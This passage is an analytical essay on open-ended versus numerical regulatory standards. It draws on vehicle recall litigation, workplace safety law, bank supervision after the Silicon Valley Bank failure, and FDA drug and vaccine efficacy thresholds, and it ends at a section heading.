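Vehicle recalls provide a longer record of orders based on an open standard. In the late 1960s, wheels were breaking on General Motors (GM) pickup trucks. GM had fitted about 810,000 of these wheels to some 200,000 trucks. It blamed owners for overloading the trucks, often with heavy camper bodies, and in 1969 it offered free replacement wheels for trucks with campers or other special bodies. In November 1970 the safety agency found the wheels on the remaining trucks defective too and directed GM to notify the owners. GM refused, and the government sued. The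 law then required manufacturers only to warn owners of defects, and Congress added the duty to repair them for free in 1974.

In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually called the *Wheels* case, the D.C. Circuit defined a defect as a significant number of failures in normal operation. Normal operation includes abuse by owners that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but not ordinary ageing and wear. The court set no figure for "significant", which depends on the component, the circumstances and the number of failures. If a part should last as long as the vehicle, as a wheel should, the government does not have to show why it failed. The manufacturer can then defend itself by proving that owners misused the part in ways it could not have foreseen.

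*United States v. General Motors Corp* (D.D.C. 1987), a federal trial court ruling, described a significant number as any number that is not trivial, even if it is not a substantial percentage of the total. In the *Wheels* case, the government had submitted sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures, about one for every 1,900 wheels fitted. A fixed threshold of, say, 1 per cent would have protected GM, and the open standard made the government's case easier to prove than many plausible numerical thresholds would have.

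The government did not win the 1975 appeal outright. The trial court had ruled in its favour without a trial because it considered the cause of the failures irrelevant. The D.C. Circuit reversed because GM was entitled to present evidence of unforeseeable overloading, and it sent the case back for further proceedings more than four years after the agency's directive. During the appeal, the court made GM send owners an interim notice about the dispute.

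Two years later the government had more success in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, a case about steering parts called pitman arms. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the government should have won without a trial, and the Supreme Court declined to hear GM's appeal. In a separate case about carburetors, GM argued that the fault might not be dangerous enough to count as an "unreasonable risk," and the D.C. Circuit applied a "commonsense" reading of that phrase. Each ruling made the open standard a little more predictable, which is consistent with Kaplow's theory.

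This run of success ended with GM's X-cars, which the government said tended to skid because their rear brakes locked too early. The government lost at trial and again on appeal. In *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the D.C. Circuit contrasted the circumstantial evidence of brake failure with the many broken parts in the earlier cases. A broken wheel is plainly a failure, but a skid can also result from ice, worn tyres or bad driving. A minimum standard for stopping performance would have helped the government, because it would have distinguished faulty cars from normal ones without the need to reconstruct past accidents.

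### Tesla's recall without a court order

NHTSA used the same open standard in its investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The agency opened the investigation in 2021 after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. It came to believe that the system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, although no federal standard set how attentive a driver had to be or how often a car had to issue warnings. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million vehicles and sent them a software update with more warnings and controls.

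This is good evidence that a regulator can obtain a fix without a numerical threshold, although NHTSA never had to defend its view in court. Tesla also had little reason to fight, because the fix was cheap compared with replacing parts. The lack of a threshold caused more difficulty afterwards, because without a required level of driver attention, NHTSA had no agreed way to tell whether the update was adequate. It opened a new inquiry into that question in April 2024, partly because updated cars had continued to crash.

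### Workplace duties in the United States and Britain

OSHA's case against SeaWorld under the General Duty Clause refutes the strong claim that an oversight body needs a numerical threshold to compel a fix. In 2010 a killer whale at SeaWorld in Florida killed a trainer, Dawn Brancheau. No OSHA standard covered work with whales, so OSHA cited the company under the clause. SeaWorld contested the citation, but an administrative law judge ruled against it and required it to protect trainers with physical barriers, a minimum distance or equally effective measures. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision by two votes to one. It rejected SeaWorld's fair-notice argument, partly because the company's own safety programme and incident records showed that it knew of the danger. The fines totalled only $12,000, but the trainers did not return to the water with the whales during shows.

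The dissenting judge, Brett Kavanaugh, argued that sports and entertainment often involve obvious physical risks, and that Congress had not authorised the Labor Department to decide which risks were acceptable. Because he disputed the agency's authority over shows of this kind, a numerical limit would not have answered his objection.

In *National Realty* (1973), the same appeals court held that to win a general duty case, OSHA must also identify the particular steps the employer should have taken and show that they were feasible and likely to be useful. That requirement avoids much of the trouble in *LabMD*. The statute can stay vague because the agency has to tell each employer what to change, and the employer can dispute the proposed change before it can be punished for disobeying an order.

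British law places more of the burden on the employer. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a miner's widow sued after an unsupported section of an underground roadway collapsed and killed him. The Board argued that supporting the roadway had not been "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The precaution's cost must therefore exceed the value of the expected harm it would prevent by a wide margin, which the court did not quantify. The Board lost because it had not shown such a disproportion.

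*Edwards* was a claim for compensation, so it doesn't prove that a regulator could have ordered the repair. But the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 made "reasonably practicable" the basis of employers' general duties and gave inspectors the power to issue improvement notices, which employers can challenge before a tribunal. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, which is a second way to make an open standard enforceable without a number. Under the American General Duty Clause, the inspector has to prove that a better precaution was feasible.

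### The proof needed to set a number

An agency that prefers to set a numerical limit must first justify it. In 1978 OSHA cut the workplace limit for benzene, an industrial chemical, from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies had linked high exposures to leukaemia, but the agency had little evidence about exposures near 10 parts per million. Its policy was to presume that no level of a cancer-causing substance is safe unless proven otherwise, so it set the limit at the lowest level it considered feasible.

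In 1980 the Supreme Court affirmed a lower court's decision to strike down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices on this point, concluded that OSHA must find that a workplace poses a significant risk before it issues a permanent standard, and that it could not shift that burden to industry. He wrote that a workplace could be "safe" without being free of all risk. He added that the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket" and did not call for scientific certainty. For example, he suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. He left the range between them to the agency's judgement.

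Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote for a different reason. He argued that Congress had given OSHA no guidance on how safe a workplace must be when no safe level is known. That theory has not prevailed. In 2023 another federal appeals court rejected a similar challenge to OSHA's power to write safety standards, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

The Benzene case concerned OSHA's power to write a rule, and the Court did not hold that an order to a particular firm needs a number. The case does show how long it can take to set one. OSHA carried out a risk assessment and reissued the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt. Until then, an employer whose workers breathed 8 parts per million was within the federal limit.

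### Agencies' readings of vague statutes since 2024

For forty years, courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although an agency's experience may still persuade them. An agency that applies an old, open-ended standard to a new kind of product is now more likely to lose, because it must convince the court that its reading is the best one, not merely a reasonable one.

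The effect is smaller where Congress has deliberately left a judgement to the agency. The Court recognised that statutes sometimes do this with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", and in those cases a judge checks that the agency has stayed within its authority and explained its decision. Many open safety standards use such words, so parties will dispute which standards give the agency discretion.

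*Loper Bright* may also weaken firms' fair-notice defence. The Third Circuit reasoned in *Wyndham* that firms deserve more notice when courts defer to agencies, because an agency's reading may depend on technical expertise or politics and is harder to predict. If the court interprets the statute itself, the firm needs notice only of what the statute means. The company had insisted that the FTC's views deserved no deference, so it lost its claim to "ascertainable certainty". By the same logic, firms today have a better chance of defeating an agency's interpretation but a weaker claim that they lacked fair notice. *General Electric* is less affected, since it concerned an agency's reading of its own regulations, which *Loper Bright* did not address.

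Another 2024 decision, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, makes some penalties harder to impose. The Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission must go before a jury, instead of its own judges, to obtain civil penalties for fraud. Agencies with similar in-house systems may have to do the same, which would make contested penalties slower and more expensive. The Court did not overrule a 1977 decision that allows OSHA to impose penalties without a jury. Its reasoning in *Jarkesy* also depended on the penalties being meant to punish, so an order that only requires a firm to correct a hazard is easier to defend.

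## The bank supervision record: capital ratios and everything else

US bank supervisors apply both numerical thresholds and an open standard to the same banks. If a bank's capital falls below fixed ratios, it faces compulsory steps on a set timetable. For most other problems, such as weak management or unstable funding, supervisors rely on their power to stop "unsafe or unsound" practices. Their record is therefore closer than most to the comparison needed to test the weaker claim, although capital shortfalls and bad management also differ in ways unrelated to the type of rule.

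Three federal agencies supervise U.S. banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that belong to its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises most other state-chartered banks.

### Prompt corrective action, step by step

In 1991, after a wave of failures among banks and savings and loans, Congress created a system called prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories by their capital. The leverage ratio is a bank's core capital divided by its total assets. The risk-based ratios count risky assets, such as business loans, more heavily than safe ones, such as government bonds. The table gives the ratios in force for national banks in July 2026, from eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*.

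| Category | Leverage ratio | Total risk-based ratio | Tier 1 risk-based ratio | Common equity tier 1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% or more | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more |
| Undercapitalized | below 4% | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 3% | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% |
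| Critically undercapitalized | tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

The adequately capitalized row lists the minimum ratios, and a bank that misses any one of them is undercapitalized. A bank's category also determines which duties the U.S. Code imposes on the bank and its regulator.

A bank with $10 billion of assets, a leverage ratio of 5.2 per cent and comfortable margins on its other ratios is well capitalized. If loan losses reduce its leverage ratio to 4.6 per cent, it becomes adequately capitalized. It still meets the minimum requirements and can operate much as before, but it may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. A $70 million dividend would do so by cutting the ratio to about 3.9 per cent.

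Further losses take the ratio to 3.8 per cent. The bank is now undercapitalized, although about $21 million of new capital would restore the ratio to 4 per cent. The bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for rebuilding its capital, and the regulator generally has 60 days to decide on it. The regulator may accept the plan only if its assumptions are realistic and any company that controls the bank guarantees that the bank will comply. Until the regulator accepts a plan, the bank may not let its average assets grow from one quarter to the next, and it needs approval to open branches, buy companies or enter new lines of business. If the bank misses the deadline for the plan, the regulator must treat it as significantly undercapitalized, even though its ratio is well above 3 per cent.

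In that category the regulator must take at least one stronger measure from a list that includes replacing directors and shrinking the bank. The law presumes that the regulator will make the bank sell shares or merge, restrict its dealings with affiliated companies and limit the interest it pays on deposits. The regulator can skip these steps if it determines that they would not help. The bank may not give senior executives bonuses or pay rises without the regulator's written approval.

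Finally, the bank's tangible equity, which leaves out assets such as goodwill, falls to 1.9 per cent of total assets, so the bank is critically undercapitalized. After 60 days it must stop payments on its subordinated debt, which ranks behind its other debts. Within 90 days the regulator must put the bank into receivership or, with the FDIC's agreement, conservatorship. The regulator may take another course if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why that would be better, but it must renew this decision every 90 days. If the bank's capital is still that low on average in the calendar quarter beginning 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must put it into receivership. A bank is exempt from this last requirement if it has positive net worth, its finances are improving, and the heads of the regulator and the FDIC both certify that they do not expect it to fail.

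The timetable is designed to close a bank while it still has some capital, so that its losses do not fall on the insurance fund. At 1.9 per cent, the bank in the example has $190 million left on paper. But if its assets would sell for 5 per cent less than their recorded value, it already owes $310 million more than they are worth.

Congress had adopted something close to Kydland and Prescott's remedy for regulators who put off painful decisions, though with several exceptions. It also connected the ratios to the open standard. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, a regulator may treat a bank as one category lower if its condition is unsafe or unsound, or if it has not corrected a poor rating for management or liquidity. But a well capitalized bank would drop only to adequately capitalized, where none of the compulsory recovery measures apply, so the link is weakest for a bank with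 plenty of capital and dangerous management.

### The numbers Congress withdrew in 1994

Section 39 of the 1991 law originally required the agencies to set numerical thresholds for more than capital, including a maximum ratio of classified assets to capital. Classified assets are mainly loans that examiners consider unlikely to be repaid in full. The agencies also had to set minimum earnings sufficient to absorb losses and, according to the former text that CustomsMobile reproduces, a minimum ratio of market value to book value for publicly traded shares "to the extent feasible".

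Congress removed these requirements in September 1994, before they had produced much of a record. The current text (OpenJurist, *12 USC 1831p1*) lets agencies set standards for asset quality and earnings "by regulation or guideline". The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas' *Final Guidelines and Rule on Interagency Safety and Soundness Standards* (1995) announced the first guidelines in July 1995. These set an open standard, under which banks should have controls appropriate to their size and the risks of their activities.

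Choosing guidelines over regulations also loosened the obligation on regulators. An agency must demand a corrective plan when a bank breaches a standard in a regulation, but it may decide whether to demand one when the standard is only in a guideline. The 1994 change therefore combined the loss of the numbers with the loss of a duty to act, and it is hard to tell which mattered more. Regulators made little use of the power they still had. Federal Reserve officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that they had never used section 39 to escalate a concern, and FDIC officials reported three uses since January 2018.

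The 1994 change may not be to blame for the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in 2023, because the original ratios might well have missed the bank's problems. Examiners rated its asset quality and earnings as satisfactory until the end. Its trouble came from safe bonds that had lost value and depositors who could withdraw their money quickly. Section 39 mentions interest-rate exposure and asset growth, both central to the failure, but lists them among the operational and managerial standards, for which it requires no ratio.

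### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew 198 per cent between 2019 and 2021, while median assets at a group of 19 similar banks grew 33 per cent. Many of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of the deposit money into long-term bonds, which fell in value when interest rates rose.

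Federal Reserve examiners had noticed in 2018 that the bank's funding was concentrated and potentially volatile. They issued "matters requiring attention" and, for more serious problems, "matters requiring immediate attention". The table combines both kinds of supervisory finding, using figures from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023). Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

| Year | Findings issued to SVB | Findings on liquidity or risk management | Overall rating | Liquidity rating |
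|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2019 | 14 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2020 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2021 | 19 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 2022 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2023, until the failure | 1 | 0 | none | none |

Examiners issued SVB 68 findings in a little over five years. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, 31 were still open when the bank closed, about three times the average for similar banks. For most of this period, the ratings hardly reflected the findings. In August 2021, a review found "foundational shortcomings" in how SVB tested and planned for a loss of funding, yet the bank kept the best possible liquidity rating until June 2022.

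On 30 June 2022, examiners lowered SVB's overall and management ratings from 2 to 3. On 17 August they told the bank that they intended to begin an enforcement action through a memorandum of understanding. Such a memorandum is an informal, unpublished agreement, so even if the Federal Reserve had finished it, SVB would not have been under a formal legal order. Staff kept the draft open while they completed more examinations, and senior officials had to review some of its provisions. It was still unfinished when the bank failed, almost seven months after the August notice.

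On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise capital. Customers tried to withdraw more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the day after. California's bank regulator closed SVB on 10 March.

No capital threshold had obliged anyone to act. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), SVB's parent company had a common equity tier 1 ratio of 12 per cent at the end of 2022, higher than the average for banks of its size. But SVB had more than $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity, equal to 89 per cent of the bank's common equity tier 1 capital. Accounting rules let it leave these losses out of its capital. A ratio that deducted them would have been far below the 4.5 per cent minimum, so the reported ratio was a poor measure of the bank's capital, even though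 capital was the right thing to measure.

Signature Bank, a New York bank under FDIC supervision, failed two days after SVB. In 2018 the FDIC had recommended that Signature improve its liquidity stress tests and contingency funding plan, and these recommendations were still open in 2023. The FDIC rated the bank satisfactory overall until the day before it failed, when the agency lowered the rating from 2 to 5 and issued its first enforcement action against the bank. Signature's common equity tier 1 ratio was 10 per cent at the end of 2022, which also exceeded the regulatory requirement.

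In March 2023 the FDIC estimated the cost of the two failures at $22.5 billion. About $19.2 billion of this was for protecting uninsured depositors, and the law requires the FDIC to recover that part through special charges on banks. GAO later put the estimated net loss to the insurance fund at $3.2 billion.

### GAO's recommendations and the regulators' objections

GAO had been warning since the 1990s that capital falls too late to be a good signal. In 2011 it recommended that regulators consider additional triggers tied to specific unsafe practices, and advise Congress on how to change prompt corrective action. The regulators set up a working group, which decided not to recommend noncapital triggers. Federal Reserve officials later acknowledged to GAO that they had not carefully considered the advantages and disadvantages of such triggers.

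GAO's April 2023 review described this as a missed opportunity. In March 2024, GAO recommended that Congress consider requiring noncapital triggers, which could cover interest-rate risk, concentrated assets or poor management. It also told the Federal Reserve to write clearer escalation procedures with measurable criteria. Under the existing procedures, examiners were to consider how many findings were open and how material they were, but the procedures did not specify how many would justify escalation or define "material".

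GAO lists both recommendations as open. Congress had taken no action by February 2026, and Federal Reserve staff reported in August 2026 that they were still evaluating their procedures. The FDIC changed its own rules sooner, telling examiners in August 2023 to consider enforcement whenever a serious finding remained uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and to justify in writing any decision not to escalate. Had this instruction been in place earlier, it might have brought Signature's case to senior managers as early as 2019. It sets a time limit for correcting a finding but does not require anyone to decide how much liquidity is enough.

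Regulators' objections to noncapital triggers deserve some weight. FDIC officials said the factors behind one crisis may be irrelevant to the next. A trigger based on bad mortgages would have helped in 2007 but not with SVB. A trigger for unrealised bond losses would have flagged SVB, but probably also many banks that survived. In GAO's November 2024 report *Bank Supervision*, Federal Reserve officials raised the concern that banks may hoard the liquid assets they hold for emergencies if they expect punishment for falling below a minimum. If a trigger depends on market prices, traders who know the consequences may also have an incentive to push prices towards it.

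These are good reasons to choose triggers carefully, but they don't explain why the Federal Reserve still hasn't adopted early-intervention standards for large bank holding companies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required it to adopt them by January 2012 and to base them on forward-looking measures as well as capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never completed it. Officials told GAO that other rules covered much of the same ground, and in May 2025 the Federal Reserve's chair wrote that it was still assessing what to do.

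### How much of the delay a missing number explains

One simple explanation for why supervisors acted late at SVB is that no threshold other than capital forced them to act, and some evidence supports it. Large banks have to meet a liquidity coverage ratio, which requires enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, but SVB was exempt after the Federal Reserve relaxed its rules in 2019. The Federal Reserve's review estimated that under the earlier rules SVB would have been about 9 per cent short of the requirement in December 2022 and 17 per cent short in February 2023. A breach in December would have obliged the bank to report the shortfall and plan a remedy about three months before it failed, which might still have been too late.

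But capital thresholds also have a poor record. GAO concluded that prompt corrective action had not achieved its principal goal of preventing widespread losses to the insurance fund. A fixed threshold also may not prevent forbearance, because a lenient regulator can help a bank stay above it. In 2008 IndyMac's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, let the mortgage lender count $18 million it received in May as part of its capital at the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the well capitalized category for that quarter, but the bank failed in July.

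Part of the problem at SVB was that examiners were slow to recognise the danger. In 2021 the bank moved into the Federal Reserve's programme for large banks, where a bigger examination team with a liquidity specialist found weaknesses that the previous team had missed. Before then, examiners would have had trouble justifying an order about liquidity, with or without a threshold, because they had rated the bank's liquidity as strong.

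Slow procedure better explains what happened after SVB's June 2022 downgrade. Under the Federal Reserve's existing guidance, an overall rating of 3 generally led to informal enforcement, and the Fed's examiners began an action within weeks but took too long to finish it. Another large institution that the Fed downgraded that month also faced a long delay, waiting about ten months for its informal action. The OCC, by contrast, addresses this kind of delay directly by aiming to present a proposed enforcement action within 180 days of starting the examination work that revealed the problem.

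Supervisors also seem to have lacked urgency. In May 2022 they gave SVB seven more months to fix one of the serious findings from the previous November, because the bank was making progress. The Federal Reserve's review blamed a less assertive approach to supervision, in which staff waited for more evidence even though the weaknesses were already clear. Under the commitment models, a binding threshold would have helped, but so would a duty to act on overdue findings.

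The lack of a binding written standard may have mattered more than the lack of a number. The Federal Reserve had published detailed expectations about how boards should manage risk, but only as guidance, and under its own rules it will not bring an enforcement action for failing to follow guidance. It could still have alleged an unsafe or unsound practice, but it would have had to build the case from the general law. Since 2014 the OCC has had enforceable risk management guidelines, written mostly in words rather than numbers, for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Its examiners told GAO that these guidelines make escalation easier. In November 2024 GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve decide whether to adopt something similar, and it lists that recommendation as open too.

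### Fixes without a capital breach

Supervisors have compelled expensive changes at banks that met every capital requirement. GAO's November 2024 report describes a community bank that was expanding its financial-technology business without adequate planning. The OCC first issued findings, then required a safety and soundness plan, and took formal enforcement action when the bank did not comply with the plan and kept growing. GAO found that the OCC generally followed its escalation procedures in the cases GAO examined, but that sample does not support conclusions about all OCC banks.

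Courts have upheld orders of this kind. In 2012 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the FDIC against Frontier State Bank of Oklahoma City, which had used short-term borrowing to buy long-term mortgage securities. That mismatch resembles SVB's, and the ruling shows that regulators could use the open standard to address interest-rate risk before a bank ran out of capital. Courts have also limited the standard. In 1981 the Fifth Circuit rejected a savings regulator's argument that a lender's contracts were unsafe because they might damage public confidence, warning that this reasoning "would result in open-ended supervision".

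From 2011, as part of its stress tests, the Federal Reserve reviewed large banks' plans for dividends and share buybacks each year. It could object if a bank's projected capital fell below a minimum in a simulated recession or if the bank's planning was poor. In 2014 it objected to five plans. Only Zions fell below a minimum. Citigroup and the US arms of HSBC, RBS and Santander met the minimum ratios, but the Fed objected to the quality of their planning. Citigroup could not carry out its planned dividend increase and buyback, but it reworked its process and passed the following year. Santander's US arm took longer to pass, with further objections in 2015 and 2016.

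These banks needed the Federal Reserve's approval before they could pay out more money, so doubt counted against them, as it does in drug approval. The stress tests are therefore better evidence about permission systems than about orders to fix a problem. They also show that an oversight power can be politically fragile when it isn't tied to a numerical threshold. Banks complained that the qualitative criteria were opaque, and the Federal Reserve exempted smaller firms from qualitative objections in 2017 and most of the others in 2019.

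Wells Fargo is a clearer case of a compelled fix. Its employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and in February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The order cited failures of governance and risk management, although Wells Fargo's capital was well above the minimum. To have the cap lifted, the bank had to strengthen its board's oversight and its controls, have independent reviewers check the work, and satisfy the Federal Reserve that the changes were in place. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025.

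The cap was a number, but it penalised slow progress and did not define adequate risk management. That remained a matter of judgement for more than seven years, during which Wells Fargo lost the chance to grow. In *LabMD*, uncertainty about what counted as reasonable security made the order unenforceable. Here a similar uncertainty put pressure on the bank, because the cap was easy to measure and stayed in force until the regulator was satisfied. But the bank had consented to the order, so no court tested whether the Federal Reserve could have imposed it over the bank's objection.

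### The new meaning of "unsafe or unsound"

Since 2025 the agencies have been narrowing the open standard. For decades, courts and regulators relied on a description that John Horne, a savings regulator, gave Congress in 1966. He described an unsafe or unsound practice as one contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation, whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. The OCC and the FDIC proposed a narrower definition in October 2025 and issued it as a final rule in August 2026. *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, gives the rule's effective date as 2 November.

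Under the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice must still be imprudent to count as unsafe or unsound, but it must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or be likely, if it continues, to do so or to create a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. The threshold for a supervisory finding is lower, and examiners may issue one if they could reasonably expect such harm under current or foreseeable conditions, or if the bank has broken a banking law. For lesser weaknesses they may offer "supervisory observations", which the bank is free to ignore. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, reported that the change raises the threshold for formal criticism.

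The agencies considered putting numbers into the definition and decided against it. They had asked whether "likely" should mean a minimum probability, such as 10 or 51 per cent, and some commenters wanted "material" to mean a set dollar loss or a set fall in the capital ratio. The agencies replied that nobody can precisely quantify the probability of future events, and that materiality depends on an examiner's judgement of the facts. A 51 per cent threshold would have been hard to apply, since an examiner could rarely prove that the chance of serious losses was 55 per cent instead of 45. But without a threshold, a bank and its regulator can disagree about whether a practice with a one-in-five chance of ruining the bank is "likely" to harm it. Several commenters objected that the rule would prevent supervisors from dealing with such improbable but severe risks until it was too late.

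The agencies argued that the new standard for findings could have dealt with SVB, because throughout 2022 examiners could reasonably have foreseen a large rise in interest rates. That may be true, but SVB's supervisors already had findings and failed to turn them into an enforceable order in time. The rule makes that step harder by requiring likely harm, where Horne spoke of possible consequences. It also states that failing to correct a finding is not, by itself, an unsafe or unsound practice, so an agency that wants to escalate an overdue finding must show likely harm or rely on another ground, such as a violation of law.

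Signature's case might fare better under the new rule. The agencies give inadequate contingency funding as an example of a weakness that could threaten the insurance fund before it harms a bank's finances, and Signature's funding plan was among the problems the FDIC had raised in 2018. The rule would not have covered SVB, which answered to the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve did not join the other two agencies, but it has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

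## The drug approval record: trial endpoints and their gaps

Since 1962, US law has required drug makers to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works, without specifying how large the benefit must be or how certain. Bank regulators declined to put a number on how likely a loss must be before they can call a practice unsafe, but the FDA has spent decades attaching numbers to its equally open standard through guidance and practice. Most of these numbers do not bind the agency, so it can approve a drug that misses them or refuse one that meets them.

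### How "substantial evidence" acquired numbers

Congress added the effectiveness requirement after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The statute calls for "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has its claimed effect, according to FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). FDA regulations describe what makes a trial adequate, including a suitable comparison group and a well-defined measure of how patients respond.

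A drug trial's main measure is called its primary endpoint. A clinical endpoint records how patients feel, function or survive. A surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, is an indirect measure that should predict a clinical benefit. The drug company names the primary endpoint before the trial starts, which stops it from searching the results for something favourable. If a trial of a useless drug measured twenty unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of looking like a success, the chance of at least one apparent success would be about 40 per cent.

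That 2.5 per cent is the usual significance level. Researchers calculate how probable a result at least as favourable as theirs would be if the drug did nothing, and they count the trial as a success if this probability, the p-value, is below 0.025. Many people call this a 5 per cent level because they also count equally extreme unfavourable results. Neither figure appears in the statute, and the FDA's draft describes the level only as common.

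The FDA also traditionally expected two successful trials, since the statute refers to "investigations" in the plural. A useless drug has a 0.025 chance of passing one trial and a 0.025 × 0.025 chance of passing two independent trials. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) reports this as a drop from 250 false successes in 10,000 to 6. Since 1997 the law has let the FDA accept one trial together with "confirmatory evidence", such as results in a closely related disease.

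At a 2.5 per cent significance level, a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing its trial, but the share of successful drugs that are useless also depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a drug that works. About 90 working drugs will pass, along with 22 or 23 of the 900 useless ones, so about one success in five is false. If 500 of the drugs worked, only about one success in 37 would be false. The FDA's draft applies this reasoning, so reviewers may expect a stricter level when there is little prior reason to think a drug works. They may also accept a looser one for a severe disease that has no good treatment. A statistically significant effect must also be clinically meaningful "in FDA's judgment".

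### Margins for drugs that resemble existing ones

If a good treatment already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical. A company can instead try to show that its drug is not much worse than the existing one. The largest acceptable shortfall is called the non-inferiority margin. Suppose the existing drug is an antibiotic that cures 80 per cent of patients, and the margin is 10 percentage points. The new drug passes if the trial's confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, runs from 7 points worse to 3 points better, but fails if it runs from 12 points worse to 8 points better.

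The margin is valid only if the assumption behind it holds. If the old antibiotic adds only 8 points in this trial's patients, a new drug that does nothing is 8 points worse and could still pass if the trial is large enough. The FDA's draft warns about this problem, because similar results alone don't show whether both drugs worked or neither did.

The test for generic drugs is closer to a true pass mark. The FDA compares how much of the active ingredient reaches the blood, and how high its concentration peaks, after people take the generic and the brand-name drug. For most drugs, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of generic to brand-name must lie entirely within 80 to 125 per cent on each measure. A generic with an average ratio of 90 per cent and an interval from 78 to 104 per cent would fail, even though its average is inside the range.

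This threshold has helped the FDA get a product off the market. Patients had complained for years about Budeprion XL 300, a generic antidepressant that the FDA approved in 2006 using data from a weaker tablet. In 2012 the agency's own study found that the drug's peak concentration in the blood was only about 75 per cent of the brand's, and the manufacturer asked the FDA to withdraw the approval later that year. The result left little room for dispute, but the FDA didn't have it until almost six years after approving the tablet.

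### The efficacy threshold for COVID-19 vaccines

Guidance on a new product seldom states how much benefit the product must deliver. In June 2020, FDA's *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* recommended that a vaccine's estimated efficacy in a placebo-controlled trial be at least 50 per cent, with the lower limit of the confidence interval above 30 per cent. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says* observed that the agency appeared to be setting a precedent by specifying the benefit required.

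Efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine reduces cases. If the two groups are the same size, with v cases among vaccinated people and p among those who received the placebo, then

efficacy = 1 − v/p

and the lower limit of the 95 per cent interval is approximately

1 − (v/p) × exp(1.96 × √(1/v + 1/p)).

The first three rows of the table are invented results. The last uses the case counts from Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial.

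| Placebo cases | Vaccine cases | Estimated efficacy | Lower limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 55% | 36% | Passes |
| 40 | 18 | 55% | 22% | Fails |
| 1,000 | 520 | 48% | 42% | Fails |
| 162 | 8 | 95% | 90% | Passes |

The second vaccine looks as good as the first, but 58 cases are too few to rule out a much weaker effect. A vaccine with an estimated efficacy of exactly 50 per cent would need about 153 cases to pass. The requirement for the lower limit works like the usual significance test, except that the trial must show efficacy above 30 per cent instead of above zero. The third vaccine fails because its effect, though well established, is too small. CureVac's first vaccine had a similar result in a real trial in 2021, with an estimate of about 48 per cent and a lower limit of about 31. CureVac was seeking approval in Europe, not from the FDA, and it withdrew its application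 that October.

The threshold didn't bind the FDA, which told companies they could use another approach if it satisfied the law. Meeting it also didn't establish that a vaccine was safe. By October 2023 the FDA had removed both percentages from the guidance and asked companies only to justify their chosen values. The agency could then accept or reject a company's reasoning, but a company planning a trial no longer knew in advance what result would be enough.

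### The dispute over two months of follow-up

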